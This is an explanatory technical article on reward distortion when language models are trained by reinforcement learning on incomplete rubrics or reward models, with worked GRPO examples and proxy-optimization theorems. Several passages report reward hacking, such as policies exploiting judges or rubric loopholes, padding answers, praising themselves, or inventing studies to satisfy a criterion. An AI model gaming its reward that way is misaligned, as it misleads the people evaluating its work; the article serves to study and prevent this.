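# Reward distortion from incomplete rubrics and reward models in reinforcement learning

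## How rubrics and reward models produce a reward

Reward distortion is a side effect of training a language model on a score that leaves something out. Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that scored high. A program can often check arithmetic or computer code directly, but it can't check medical advice or a short story that way. For those tasks, developers use a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality they want. It usually comes from either a reward model, which is a network fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, or a rubric, which is a list of weighted written criteria. If either one misses something important, training can make the model worse in that respect while the score keeps rising.

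### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model in training a policy, which means a probability distribution over the answers to a given prompt.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic loop. Each episode starts with a prompt from a dataset. The policy samples an answer, the answer receives one reward, and the episode ends. Because the reward applies to the whole answer, a careful explanation and a wrong number in the same answer receive the same reward.

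The policy does not start from nothing. It starts as a capable pretrained model, and unlimited pursuit of reward could carry it a long way from whatever made it capable. The commonest remedy is a penalty on drift. In slightly simplified form, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence takes the policy's own answers, asks how many times likelier the policy makes each one than the starting model did, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. The number β sets the price of moving away. If β is 0.1, an answer that the policy has made ten times likelier costs 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 of a reward point. Only the change in probability enters the price, so a true answer and a false one pay the same.

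There remains the matter of what counts as a high score. A reward of 0.8 may be excellent on a hard prompt and dismal on an easy one. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), deals with this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy samples several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the mean of its group:

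advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer receives that advantage. Training makes the tokens more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing any one token's probability. In its experiments, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and included the KL penalty directly in the objective, with β set to 0.04.

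*OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, explains that a positive advantage means an answer scored above its group's mean. A poor answer is therefore reinforced if the others in its group score lower on average. If all the answers tie, each numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. Because the numerator is divided by the spread of the group's scores, a group with close scores can change the policy as much as one with scores that are far apart.

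### Reward models

A reward model begins with comparisons. A person, or sometimes another language model, reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. From many thousands of such picks, developers want a number for any single answer, and the standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry formula. It ties the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ on prompt x to the difference between their scores:

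P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. To fit the model, developers minimize the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the answer people chose, which raises that answer's score relative to the other's.

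Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small linear layer on top, which converts the internal state at the last token into a score. Developers mostly make a single pass through the preference data, because more passes risk overfitting. The policy then trains against the trained reward model. Because the policy may eventually write answers quite unlike the ones people compared, *DeepSeekMath* also explored retraining the reward model on fresh answers as the policy changed.

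The formula does not include the reason one answer was preferred. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview for practitioners, Wolfe points out that a single preference label has to cover every dimension of quality, and that a reward model can overfit to incidental features such as length or formatting.

### Rubrics

The idea of a rubric comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. Some rubrics grade each dimension on a scale. Others consist of what the paper calls atomic criteria, which are propositions that an answer either satisfies or does not. These are easy to turn into a reward. A judge, which is another language model, receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and returns yes or no.

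Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add up the weights of the satisfied criteria and divide by the total weight:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c₁ is 1 if the judge finds the first criterion met and 0 if not, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on through all k criteria. This coverage score is the weighted share of the rubric that the answer satisfies. With positive weights it lies between 0 and 1, so scores from long and short rubrics can be compared. With a single criterion and a program in place of the judge, the formula gives the reward used in ordinary training on checkable answers, and Gunjal and colleagues present their method as a generalization of that training.

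OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and its o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 scientific prompts. Each rubric was based on the question and a reference answer. The models were instructed to write 7 to 20 items per rubric, but the average was only 7.5. Each item falls into one of four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Weight requested from the writing model | Weight used in training |
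|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts or safety checks, without which the answer is invalid | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 3 to 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes or omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

The weighted sum used a fixed weight for each category instead of the numbers from the model that wrote the rubric. The pitfall weight is positive because the training setup counts a pitfall criterion as satisfied when the answer avoids the pitfall.

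One of the medical rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The essential criteria require the formula for the full bicarbonate deficit and the recommendation to give only about 150 milliequivalents in that time. An important criterion requires the reason for not giving the full amount at once, and an optional one gives credit for interpreting a laboratory value. The pitfall applies if the answer "does not mention" the risks of correcting too fast. The rubric covers the bicarbonate dose well, but a wrong dose of a second drug, mentioned in passing, would not lower the score.

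Even the pitfall in that rubric describes an omission, partly because the prompt for medical rubrics required every pitfall to begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A "Does not mention" pitfall gives the policy one more thing to include but does not penalize incorrect statements.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric at once and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which they call implicit aggregation. Models trained this way did best overall, scoring up to 31% higher in relative terms on a medical benchmark than models trained on a judge's rating without a rubric. Rubrics therefore improve on a judge's general impression, and their incompleteness is not a reason to abandon them. With the weighted sum, however, an outsider can trace every point to a criterion.

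### Two collections of rubrics

HealthBench is a medical benchmark that OpenAI built from 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with nearly ten criteria on average and about 48,000 in all. Each criterion has a weight, and some subtract points for faults. Researchers use HealthBench for both training and testing. In one set of experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and held out 1,000 others. *RubricRAG* (2026), a paper on writing rubrics automatically, tested on a sample of the main collection and on a separate subset of hard conversations. A HealthBench result is a rubric score, so it doesn't account for flaws that the physicians did not list.

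*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains roughly 110,000 pairs of questions and rubrics in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat, all made without physicians. Several language models draft criteria from the question and a reference answer, and a merging step combines the drafts. A last step compares two strong answers and adds stricter criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. Medical and writing questions have more than 30 criteria on average. In one medical example, a patient asks why a foot turns red some time after ankle surgery. An answer earns 10 points for explaining the circulation, another 10 for listing the warning signs that call for urgent care, and 5 for saying that physical therapy will help.

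Li and colleagues trained on these rubrics using only the criteria with positive weights. Including penalties had lowered their 14-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues saw no effect, as their policy scored 37.2% on the held-out HealthBench prompts whether or not the rubric included pitfalls. They suspect that useful pitfalls are hard to generate because the writer has to foresee how a model will go wrong.

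Dropping the penalties is reasonable given those numbers. But the policy then earns points mainly by including content and risks little by adding more, apart from a deduction that Li and colleagues apply to overlong answers. They also turned off the KL penalty.

### A false dosage

Suppose a patient asks about a fever. The rubric has three criteria: the answer names the likely cause (weight 5), lists the symptoms that call for a doctor (weight 3), and gives advice on home care (weight 2). Answer A meets only the first two, so it scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Answer B meets all three and scores 1.0, even though its home care advice gives the wrong dosage for a common painkiller, because no criterion covers dosages.

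Now put the two answers through GRPO as a group. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1.

- Answer A: (0.8 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −1
- Answer B: (1.0 − 0.9) / 0.1 = +1

Training makes B, including its false dosage, more probable and the harmless answer less probable. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size, would give −0.71 and +0.71, so the signs stay the same.) All six of the judge's verdicts are correct, and the fault is a question missing from the rubric.

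Reducing the weight on home care doesn't help either. If the weight is cut from 2 to 0.1, A scores 0.99 and B scores 1.0, but in a group of two their advantages are still −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any gap to the same size. In a larger group, the other answers would weaken this effect.

If a third answer, C, meets all three criteria and also gives the correct dosage, it scores 1.0, the same as B. The group mean is then 0.93, and the advantages are about −1.41 for A and +0.71 each for B and C. Because B and C have equal advantages, training encourages the policy to give B's false dosage as much as C's correct one.

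We can't infer much about a whole training run from one group of answers. Whether false dosages become more common depends on how often they appear in the answers that earn the extra points, and on many prompts the longer answer will also be more accurate. This single case can be fixed simply by adding a fourth criterion, with weight 5, that any dosage in the answer be correct. A passes because it states no dosage, and it scores 13/15, or 0.87. B fails and scores 10/15, or 0.67, so in this group of two A's advantage becomes positive and B's becomes negative.

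## What it means for a reward to be incomplete

In the fever example, an answer with a false dosage and an answer with the correct one both scored 1.0. A reward is incomplete with respect to an attribute if two answers to the same prompt differ in that attribute, and in nothing else that enters the score, and get the same score although the attribute makes one of them better. With r for the reward and q for the quality that the designers want, there are two such answers y and y′ with

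r(x, y) = r(x, y′) but q(x, y) > q(x, y′)

A reward also counts as incomplete when the scores are not exactly equal but their difference is negligible compared with the difference in quality. For example, a score that drops by a thousandth of a point when a dosage becomes dangerous is barely more useful than one that doesn't drop at all.

A tie shows that the reward misses a difference between two answers only if nothing else in the score differs. For example, an answer might lose two points for a false dosage and gain two for extra advice on home care. It would then tie with a shorter, correct answer, even though the reward penalizes false dosages.

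Every rubric is incomplete. Seven yes-or-no criteria, for example, allow at most 128 combinations of verdicts, and medical answers have far more than 128 levels of quality. How serious an omission is depends on which attribute is missing and how important it is to the task.

Some researchers also use narrower definitions. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion as missing when a prompt implies a checkable requirement that no criterion covers. In its example, the prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric grades only tone, grammar and spelling. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests for incompleteness by looking for an answer that gets full marks despite a defect that a separate judge confirms as serious. This test doesn't require anyone to guess the missing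 attribute in advance, but an answer can get full marks because of a judge's mistake rather than a gap in the rubric.

### The defect and the distortion

A reward can be incomplete even if nobody ever trains on it. Reward distortion is what happens to the policy afterwards, and the one does not follow automatically from the other. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard result about the KL-penalized objective. Its ideal solution is

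π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards get equal factors, so the odds between them don't change. If the starting model wrote 19 correct dosages for every false one, the ideal trained model does too. A missing attribute causes harm only if it is linked to something that earns points. In the fever example, the points for home care advice create that link because they make the model give dosages more often.

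Distortion can also grow while the defect in the reward stays the same size. *CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) analyzes an idealized process that penalizes each update for moving away from the latest policy, but not from the original model. Errors in the reward then add up from step to step. Suppose a worse answer scores 0.05 above a better one at each of 100 steps, with a step size of 1. The odds shift towards the worse answer by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the penalty is instead measured from a frozen starting model, with β set to 0.1, the same error shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.6.

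### Seven reasons for one false dosage

A false dosage can get through a rubric for several reasons, and only some of them are incompleteness.

| Fault | In the fever rubric | Is the reward incomplete? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent criterion | No criterion concerns dosages | Yes | Add one |
| Negligible weight | "Any dosage is correct" carries 0.1 of 10 points | In effect | Raise the weight |
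| Loose wording | "Gives a dosage" accepts any figure | Yes | Rewrite the criterion |
| Newly necessary criterion | The starting model never gave dosages, but the trained one does | Yes, though harmlessly at first | Add one when the behavior appears |
| Judging error | The judge accepts a false dosage as correct | No | Improve the judge |
| Offsetting | The answer loses 2 points for the dosage and gains 3 for extra advice | No | Change how the points combine |
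| Wrong target | A criterion demands the dosage from an outdated guideline | No | Replace the criterion |

Yang and colleagues give a simple example of a criterion missing from a rubric. A model asked for the capital of France correctly answers Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

Small weights are common even in rubrics written by human experts. Aich and colleagues examined 60 such rubrics, for professional and command-line tasks, and asked a simulated panel which criteria were essential. On average, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight kept 95% of the score. Whether such a small weight has the same effect as omitting the criterion depends on the other answers in the group, since GRPO magnifies a small weight only when the answers tie on nearly all the other criteria.

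When a criterion is loosely worded, a judge can apply it correctly and still pass a bad answer. In one case in *CARE*, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric required the output to be a script. The model returned Python code, which met the criterion. In another case, a criterion required detailed examples and specific studies on how music affects plants, and a general discussion that named no studies passed. The revised criterion is stricter and requires at least two named studies or experiments, but a policy could satisfy it by inventing two studies.

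Some criteria seem pointless until a model produces the answers they would penalize. Li, Song and colleagues found answers that ended by praising the assistant's own skills, and an answer about Tesla padded with the language of cryptocurrency scams. Few rubric writers would think to forbid either. By the definition, the reward was incomplete from the start because such answers were always possible, but the gap begins to matter when the policy produces them often enough for training to reinforce them.

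*CARE*, a method for revising rubrics during training, divides these problems into two kinds. The first is a flawed rubric, where a criterion has a loophole and the remedy is to rewrite it. The second is incomplete coverage, where no criterion addresses a newly emerging way of gaming the score and the remedy is to add a constraint. Both are incompleteness under the definition used here, because a good and a bad answer tie even when the judge makes no mistake.

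The distinction between a loophole in an existing criterion and incomplete coverage is also less clear than the remedies suggest. The script problem was a loophole, but the method closed it by adding a constraint. In a case of incomplete coverage, a model answered an Arabic prompt with a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols. The need to answer in Arabic existed before training, but the violation emerged during it.

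### Faults that are not omissions

Judging errors are the problem most easily confused with missing criteria, because either can give a bad answer full marks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes policies that exploit the judge from policies that exploit the rubric. To tell the two problems apart, one can imagine a judge that never errs. If a bad answer would still tie with a good one, the rubric is incomplete.

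Unlike a missing criterion, one that rewards the wrong thing can change the score when quality hasn't changed, or move it in the wrong direction. Aich and colleagues give the example of a rubric that awards points for academic citations in a haiku about winter. They relate this difference to educational testing, where specialists distinguish tests that cover too little of their subject from tests whose scores also depend on irrelevant things.

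Reward models can also pick up irrelevant features. One remedy that Bhalla and colleagues describe is to measure the unwanted property and subtract it from the reward. When a reward omits a relevant attribute, there is nothing to subtract, so someone has to identify the missing attribute and find a way to measure it.

Fixing one fault can introduce the other. For example, a criterion that requires two named studies would penalize an honest answer on a subject with only one good study. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) reports that overly strict or misdirected criteria are already common. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models inspect the physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional, a benchmark built on clinicians' chats, and a majority of the models flagged 55.9% of the criteria as misaligned or too rigid.

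### Hard cases

A rubric can be incomplete with respect to some quality even when the reward is not. For example, a rubric may have no criterion for conciseness, but the judge marks long answers down anyway. The judge might fail a rambling answer on "names the likely cause" even though the answer names the cause. Because the policy trains on the judge's verdicts, the reward still penalizes length. This penalty comes from a judging error, so a more accurate judge would remove it and make the reward incomplete too.

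Relying on such a bias would be unwise, because a different judge might favor long answers. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes evidence that judges given a list of criteria tend to ignore what is not on it, and that one criterion can interfere with a judge's verdict on another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that deliberately gives judges biases to study how those biases lead to reward hacking.

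A rubric may also omit a criterion that is always met when a listed one is. Sometimes logic guarantees this. If a rubric requires output that a program can parse as JSON, a common data format, it doesn't need a separate criterion for matching brackets, because output with mismatched brackets can't be parsed.

The starting model's habits don't guarantee that a reward is complete. Suppose every answer it writes that lists warning signs also describes them accurately. The reward is still incomplete if an answer that described them inaccurately would score just as well. The gap does no harm while the habit lasts, but nothing in the score maintains the habit. The test is therefore whether any possible answer, including one the model has not yet written, could have the scored quality without the unscored one.

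The hardest case is a quality on which experts disagree, such as how many caveats a medical answer should contain. The definition requires one answer to be better, and here the experts can't agree which one is. It seems best to say that the reward is incomplete relative to a stated standard, and to name whose standard it is. Aich and colleagues use a measure that C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for the items of a test:

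content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) / half the panel

With five panelists, four votes give 0.6 and three give 0.2. The same vote could decide whether to add a missing criterion to the rubric. However, the panel in the experiments consisted of five expert profiles that GPT-5.5 generated for each task, and five roles played by one model may agree more readily than five physicians would.

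Training can still change a disputed quality that the rubric leaves out. If other criteria reward added content, for example, the number of caveats may change even though no one decided that it should.

### What the CARMO theorem proves

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a result that sounds fatal to rubrics. They treat each criterion as a number that depends on the prompt and the answer, and assume that prompts and answers come from some fixed distribution. For any finite set of criteria c₁ to cₙ, there is then a true reward R, not constant, that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the criteria. In symbols,

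min E[(R − w₁c₁ − … − wₙcₙ − b)²] = Var(R)

where the minimum is over all weights w and constants b. The right-hand side is the error from ignoring the rubric and guessing the average quality every time, so even the best choice of weights gains nothing.

In the proof, each criterion minus its average is a vector, and covariance is the dot product. The n criteria span at most n dimensions. The space of possible rewards has more dimensions than that if there are at least n + 2 distinct prompt-answer pairs, which language easily provides. Some reward is therefore perpendicular to all the criteria, meaning that it is uncorrelated with each of them.

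A rubric score can be useless for predicting true quality, as this example with four equally likely answers shows. The answers cover every combination of listing or omitting the warning signs and giving a correct or false dosage. The rubric checks only for the warning signs, so the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If true quality depends only on the dosage, its values for the same answers are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The covariance between score and quality is zero, and the best prediction of quality from the score is 0.5 for every answer.

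The example works because we chose the true quality after seeing the rubric. The theorem allows this choice. It shows that every rubric completely misses some reward, but that reward need not be the quality the rubric's designers care about. Listing the warning signs is part of a good answer to a fever question, so the score and true quality will normally be correlated. Conversely, for any true reward there is a criterion that predicts it perfectly, namely the reward itself.

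Chen and colleagues claim more than the theorem shows. They say the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero as tasks grow more diverse, however carefully the rubric is designed. But the theorem contains no probability distribution over true rewards, so it can't be used to calculate how likely a mismatch is. Gupta and colleagues are more cautious and say their theory is not meant to refute the performance of fixed criteria in complex real settings.

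They use the theorem to argue for writing new criteria for each prompt, but it supports this less than it seems to. The theorem already allows a criterion's value to depend on the prompt. The total score from a collection of prompt-specific rubrics therefore counts as a criterion, and some true reward is uncorrelated with it as well. Their claim that adaptive criteria can avoid the problem is an informal conjecture, and it assumes that the system finds criteria suited to the new reward.

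Zero correlation is also a far more severe failure than incompleteness. The fever rubric's scores could correlate well with quality across thousands of answers, and an answer with a false dosage could still get full marks. Someone has to compare a rubric with the task to learn whether it leaves out something important.

Dixit and Hosseini had their five models do this for the 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional, which have only about two criteria each. For 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of the models judged that a criterion implied by the prompt was missing. But the models often disagreed about where the faults lay. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type of fault, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 when they judged whether answers met the criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria, but no clinicians checked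 the omissions that the models flagged, so the 89.1% reflects only the models' judgment.

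## Why optimizing an incomplete reward changes what was left out

Leaving an attribute out of a reward removes the pressure to improve it, but the attribute might simply stay where it was. Training can make it worse if improving the scored attributes uses up something it depends on, such as effort or space. It can also get worse without this competition, if the highest-scoring answers happen to be poor in that attribute.

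### What happens to unmentioned attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze the effect of competition in a model of a robot that changes the world for a human. The state of the world, s, is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that the human cares about. The model makes these assumptions:

- The human's utility U(s) rises strictly with every attribute.
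- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost that also rises strictly with every attribute.
- Each attribute k has a lowest possible value, bₖ.
- The robot's proxy rises strictly with some attributes and does not depend on the others, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call unmentioned.
- All three functions are continuous, and over time the robot brings the proxy as close as it likes to its highest feasible value.

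Their first theorem is that if the state converges to some point s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned attribute k

To prove this, suppose the state has settled at the proxy's optimum while an unmentioned attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources, which the robot could use on an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state was not its optimum.

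Suppose a system has 12 units of effort to divide among three attributes of its answers, in amounts a, b and c. The true value of an answer is √a + √b + 2√c, but the proxy is only √a + √b.

| Effort on (a, b, c) | Total effort | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2), the start | 6 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 12 | 4.47 | 7.30 |
| (6, 6, 0), the proxy's optimum | 12 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| (2, 2, 8), the true optimum | 12 | 2.83 | 8.49 |

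Half of the effort is idle at the start. While the system puts that idle effort into a and b, c stays the same, and the true value rises along with the proxy. At (5, 5, 2) no idle effort is left, so any further increase in a or b has to come from c. The last step raises the proxy by 0.43 but lowers the true value by 2.40, leaving it below its starting level. The true optimum has the same proxy score as the starting point, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see no improvement in moving there.

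Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar rise and fall in a simulated system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Utility grows at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

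The loss disappears if the robot cannot change the unmentioned attributes. With c fixed at 2, every gain in the example's proxy is an equal gain in true value, and the robot stops at (5, 5, 2). In practice, it is hard to hold constant an attribute that nobody has thought to list.

### Objections to the premises

The theorem covers only proxies that omit some attributes. The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a proxy can also be wrong because it includes every attribute but weighs them too simply, or because it uses an attribute that merely correlates with the one that matters.

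Optimizing a proxy can still be dangerous even if it includes every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything humans value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the set of feasible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind drives utility down to a given level or below if and only if some efficient state has utility that low.

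In the effort example, (6, 6, 0) is efficient but worth only 4.90. Giving c a weight of 0.1 in the proxy, instead of its true weight of 2, moves the optimum to about (5.97, 5.97, 0.06), which is worth 5.38, still less than the starting point. But the theorem shows only that bad proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not estimated how likely training is to produce one.

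A second premise is that the attributes compete. Economists have studied this problem in employment, where Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks. They begin with proposals to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. If an employer can measure only the teaching of basic skills, the best bonus for it is a fraction whose numerator is

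B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₂₂ is the rate at which extra work on higher-order thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it gets harder as the teacher does more work on basic skills. Suppose both benefits are 1. If the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the two kinds of teaching compete and the numerator is 0.5, so the bonus should be smaller than if the tasks were unrelated. If the ratio is −0.5, each kind of teaching makes the other easier and the numerator is 1.5, so the bonus should be larger than if the tasks were unrelated, even though the measure is incomplete.

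When measured and unmeasured work compete for effort, it can be best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work and that the contractor can freely shift effort between measured and unmeasured work. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time, so a fixed wage is best. A fixed wage works because, in their model, people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

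In reinforcement learning, a fixed wage corresponds to a reward that is the same for every answer. Under GRPO, the policy would learn nothing from this reward and would keep the behavior of its starting model, which may already include giving correct dosages. A larger KL penalty is a less extreme choice, comparable to a smaller bonus.

Only some attributes of a model's answer compete with each other. If answers have a maximum length, a new paragraph on home care may displace a warning, but a correct dosage takes no more words than a wrong one. Some attributes may also improve together. For example, if a policy learns to work through calculations to meet one criterion, it may get other figures right too.

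The theorem also describes only the limit of optimization. Neth notes that it doesn't show how quickly the state reaches that limit, and training usually stops well before any limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes proxies that carry a limited number of bits of information about the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes such a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. But if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, some proxy improves on existing performance, however few bits it carries. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' Law.

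Stopping early is therefore a sensible remedy if the right stopping point is known. In the effort example, that point is (5, 5, 2), but the proxy is still rising there and does not indicate that the true value is about to fall.

Finally, the loss from an attribute at its minimum has to outweigh the gains from the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition for this. Consider the set of states that the cost C permits, ignoring the lower bounds, and that have utility of at least u. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Roughly, compactness means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that C forbids or that has low utility. Diminishing returns can produce this,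 for instance when each attribute adds less utility per unit of cost as it grows.

Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low enough. In his example, x and y cannot be negative, 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, the true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The proxy's optimum has a true value of about 4.25, which is worse than starting at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but better than starting at (2, 2), with a value of 4.

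The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and optimizing a proxy can do damage even under those functions. The second theorem does not cover the effort example, because the true value there never falls below zero, but optimizing the proxy still leaves that value lower than it was at the start.

Some omissions are harmless even under full optimization. If x + y cannot exceed 5 and the true value is x + 2y, maximizing y alone reaches the true optimum, because a unit of y adds more value than a unit of x. Neth therefore suggests checking whether the best feasible states have every unmentioned attribute at its minimum. If they do not, maximizing the proxy will miss them.

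### Change without a shared budget

A false dosage can become more common even when correct and false dosages take the same effort. This can happen because ideal KL-penalized training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(λR) and then rescales, where R is the reward and λ is 1/β. A larger λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization, and at λ = 0 the policy is the starting model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a proof that no other policy maximizes the objective.

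Now let c measure an omitted attribute for each answer to a prompt. Its mean under the policy is

m(λ) = Σ π₀ · c · exp(λR) / Σ π₀ · exp(λR)

where the sums run over all answers. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

dm/dλ = E[cR] − E[c] · E[R] = Cov(c, R)

with all averages taken under the policy at the current λ. The covariance is positive when answers with above-average rewards also tend to have above-average values of c. While it is positive, stronger optimization improves the omitted attribute, and once it turns negative, stronger optimization makes the attribute worse.

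The sign can change because the policy changes. Suppose the starting model gives three answers with equal probability, with (R, c) values of (0, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.4).

| λ | Mean reward | Mean of c | Cov(c, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | +0.067 |
| 1.5 | 0.729 | 0.515 | about 0 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.511 | −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.464 | −0.024 |
| Limit as λ → ∞ | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0 |

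At first, most of the change comes from the worst answer losing probability. That answer has zero reward and zero c, so both averages rise. By λ = 2 it is rare, and further optimization mainly shifts probability from the second answer to the third, which has a higher reward but less than half as much c.

The β of 0.04 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments corresponds to λ = 25, where the ideal policy in this example would have a mean c of 0.400 to three decimals. Without the KL penalty, as in the RubricHub experiments, the ideal policy is the limit itself. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that this policy maximizes reward among the answers the starting model could produce. Actual training may stop long before reaching either policy.

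Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the total change between the starting model and the ideal policy:

m(λ) − m(0) = Cov₀(c, exp(λR)) / E₀[exp(λR)]

The subscript 0 means the averages use only the starting model's answers. When λ is small, the right-hand side is approximately λ · Cov₀(c, R). When λ is large, the exponential gives most of the weight to the answers with the highest rewards, so a few rare answers can reverse the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They also derive a similar formula for picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, which can change an omitted attribute even without training.

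A stronger KL penalty slows the change but does not by itself alter its direction. For small λ, *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) approximates the KL divergence as ½λ² times the variance of the reward. Combining that with the small-λ formula gives a rule of thumb:

change in the mean of c, in standard deviations ≈ correlation of c and R × √(2 · KL)

With a correlation of −0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.02, the omitted attribute falls by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

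### When an omission helps or harms

If the mean of c is the same at every level of reward, the overall mean of c doesn't change with λ. Zero covariance in the starting model is not enough. If the third answer in the example were (1, 0), the covariance would start at zero, but the mean of c would still fall from 0.333 to 0.245 at λ = 2 and approach zero as λ grows.

Omitting an attribute from the reward is helpful, or at least harmless, if the highest-scoring answers are also better than average on that attribute, because training then improves it too. This may be common when one underlying ability, such as medical knowledge, improves both the score and the omitted attribute. Errors in a reward can also speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, even with the true reward, training can shift probability toward mediocre answers and stall for an arbitrarily long time.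 A reward that scores those answers lower than they deserve can avoid the delay. Leaving out the one criterion that a mediocre answer satisfies could have that effect, though a rubric writer could hardly rely on it.

A policy can improve overall even when the omitted attribute declines. In the three-answer example, the mean reward rises by 0.5 from start to limit, and the mean of c falls by 0.067. If true quality is R + wc, the policy ends up worse than the starting model only if w is greater than 7.5. Even with a smaller w, a reward that included c might have produced a better policy.

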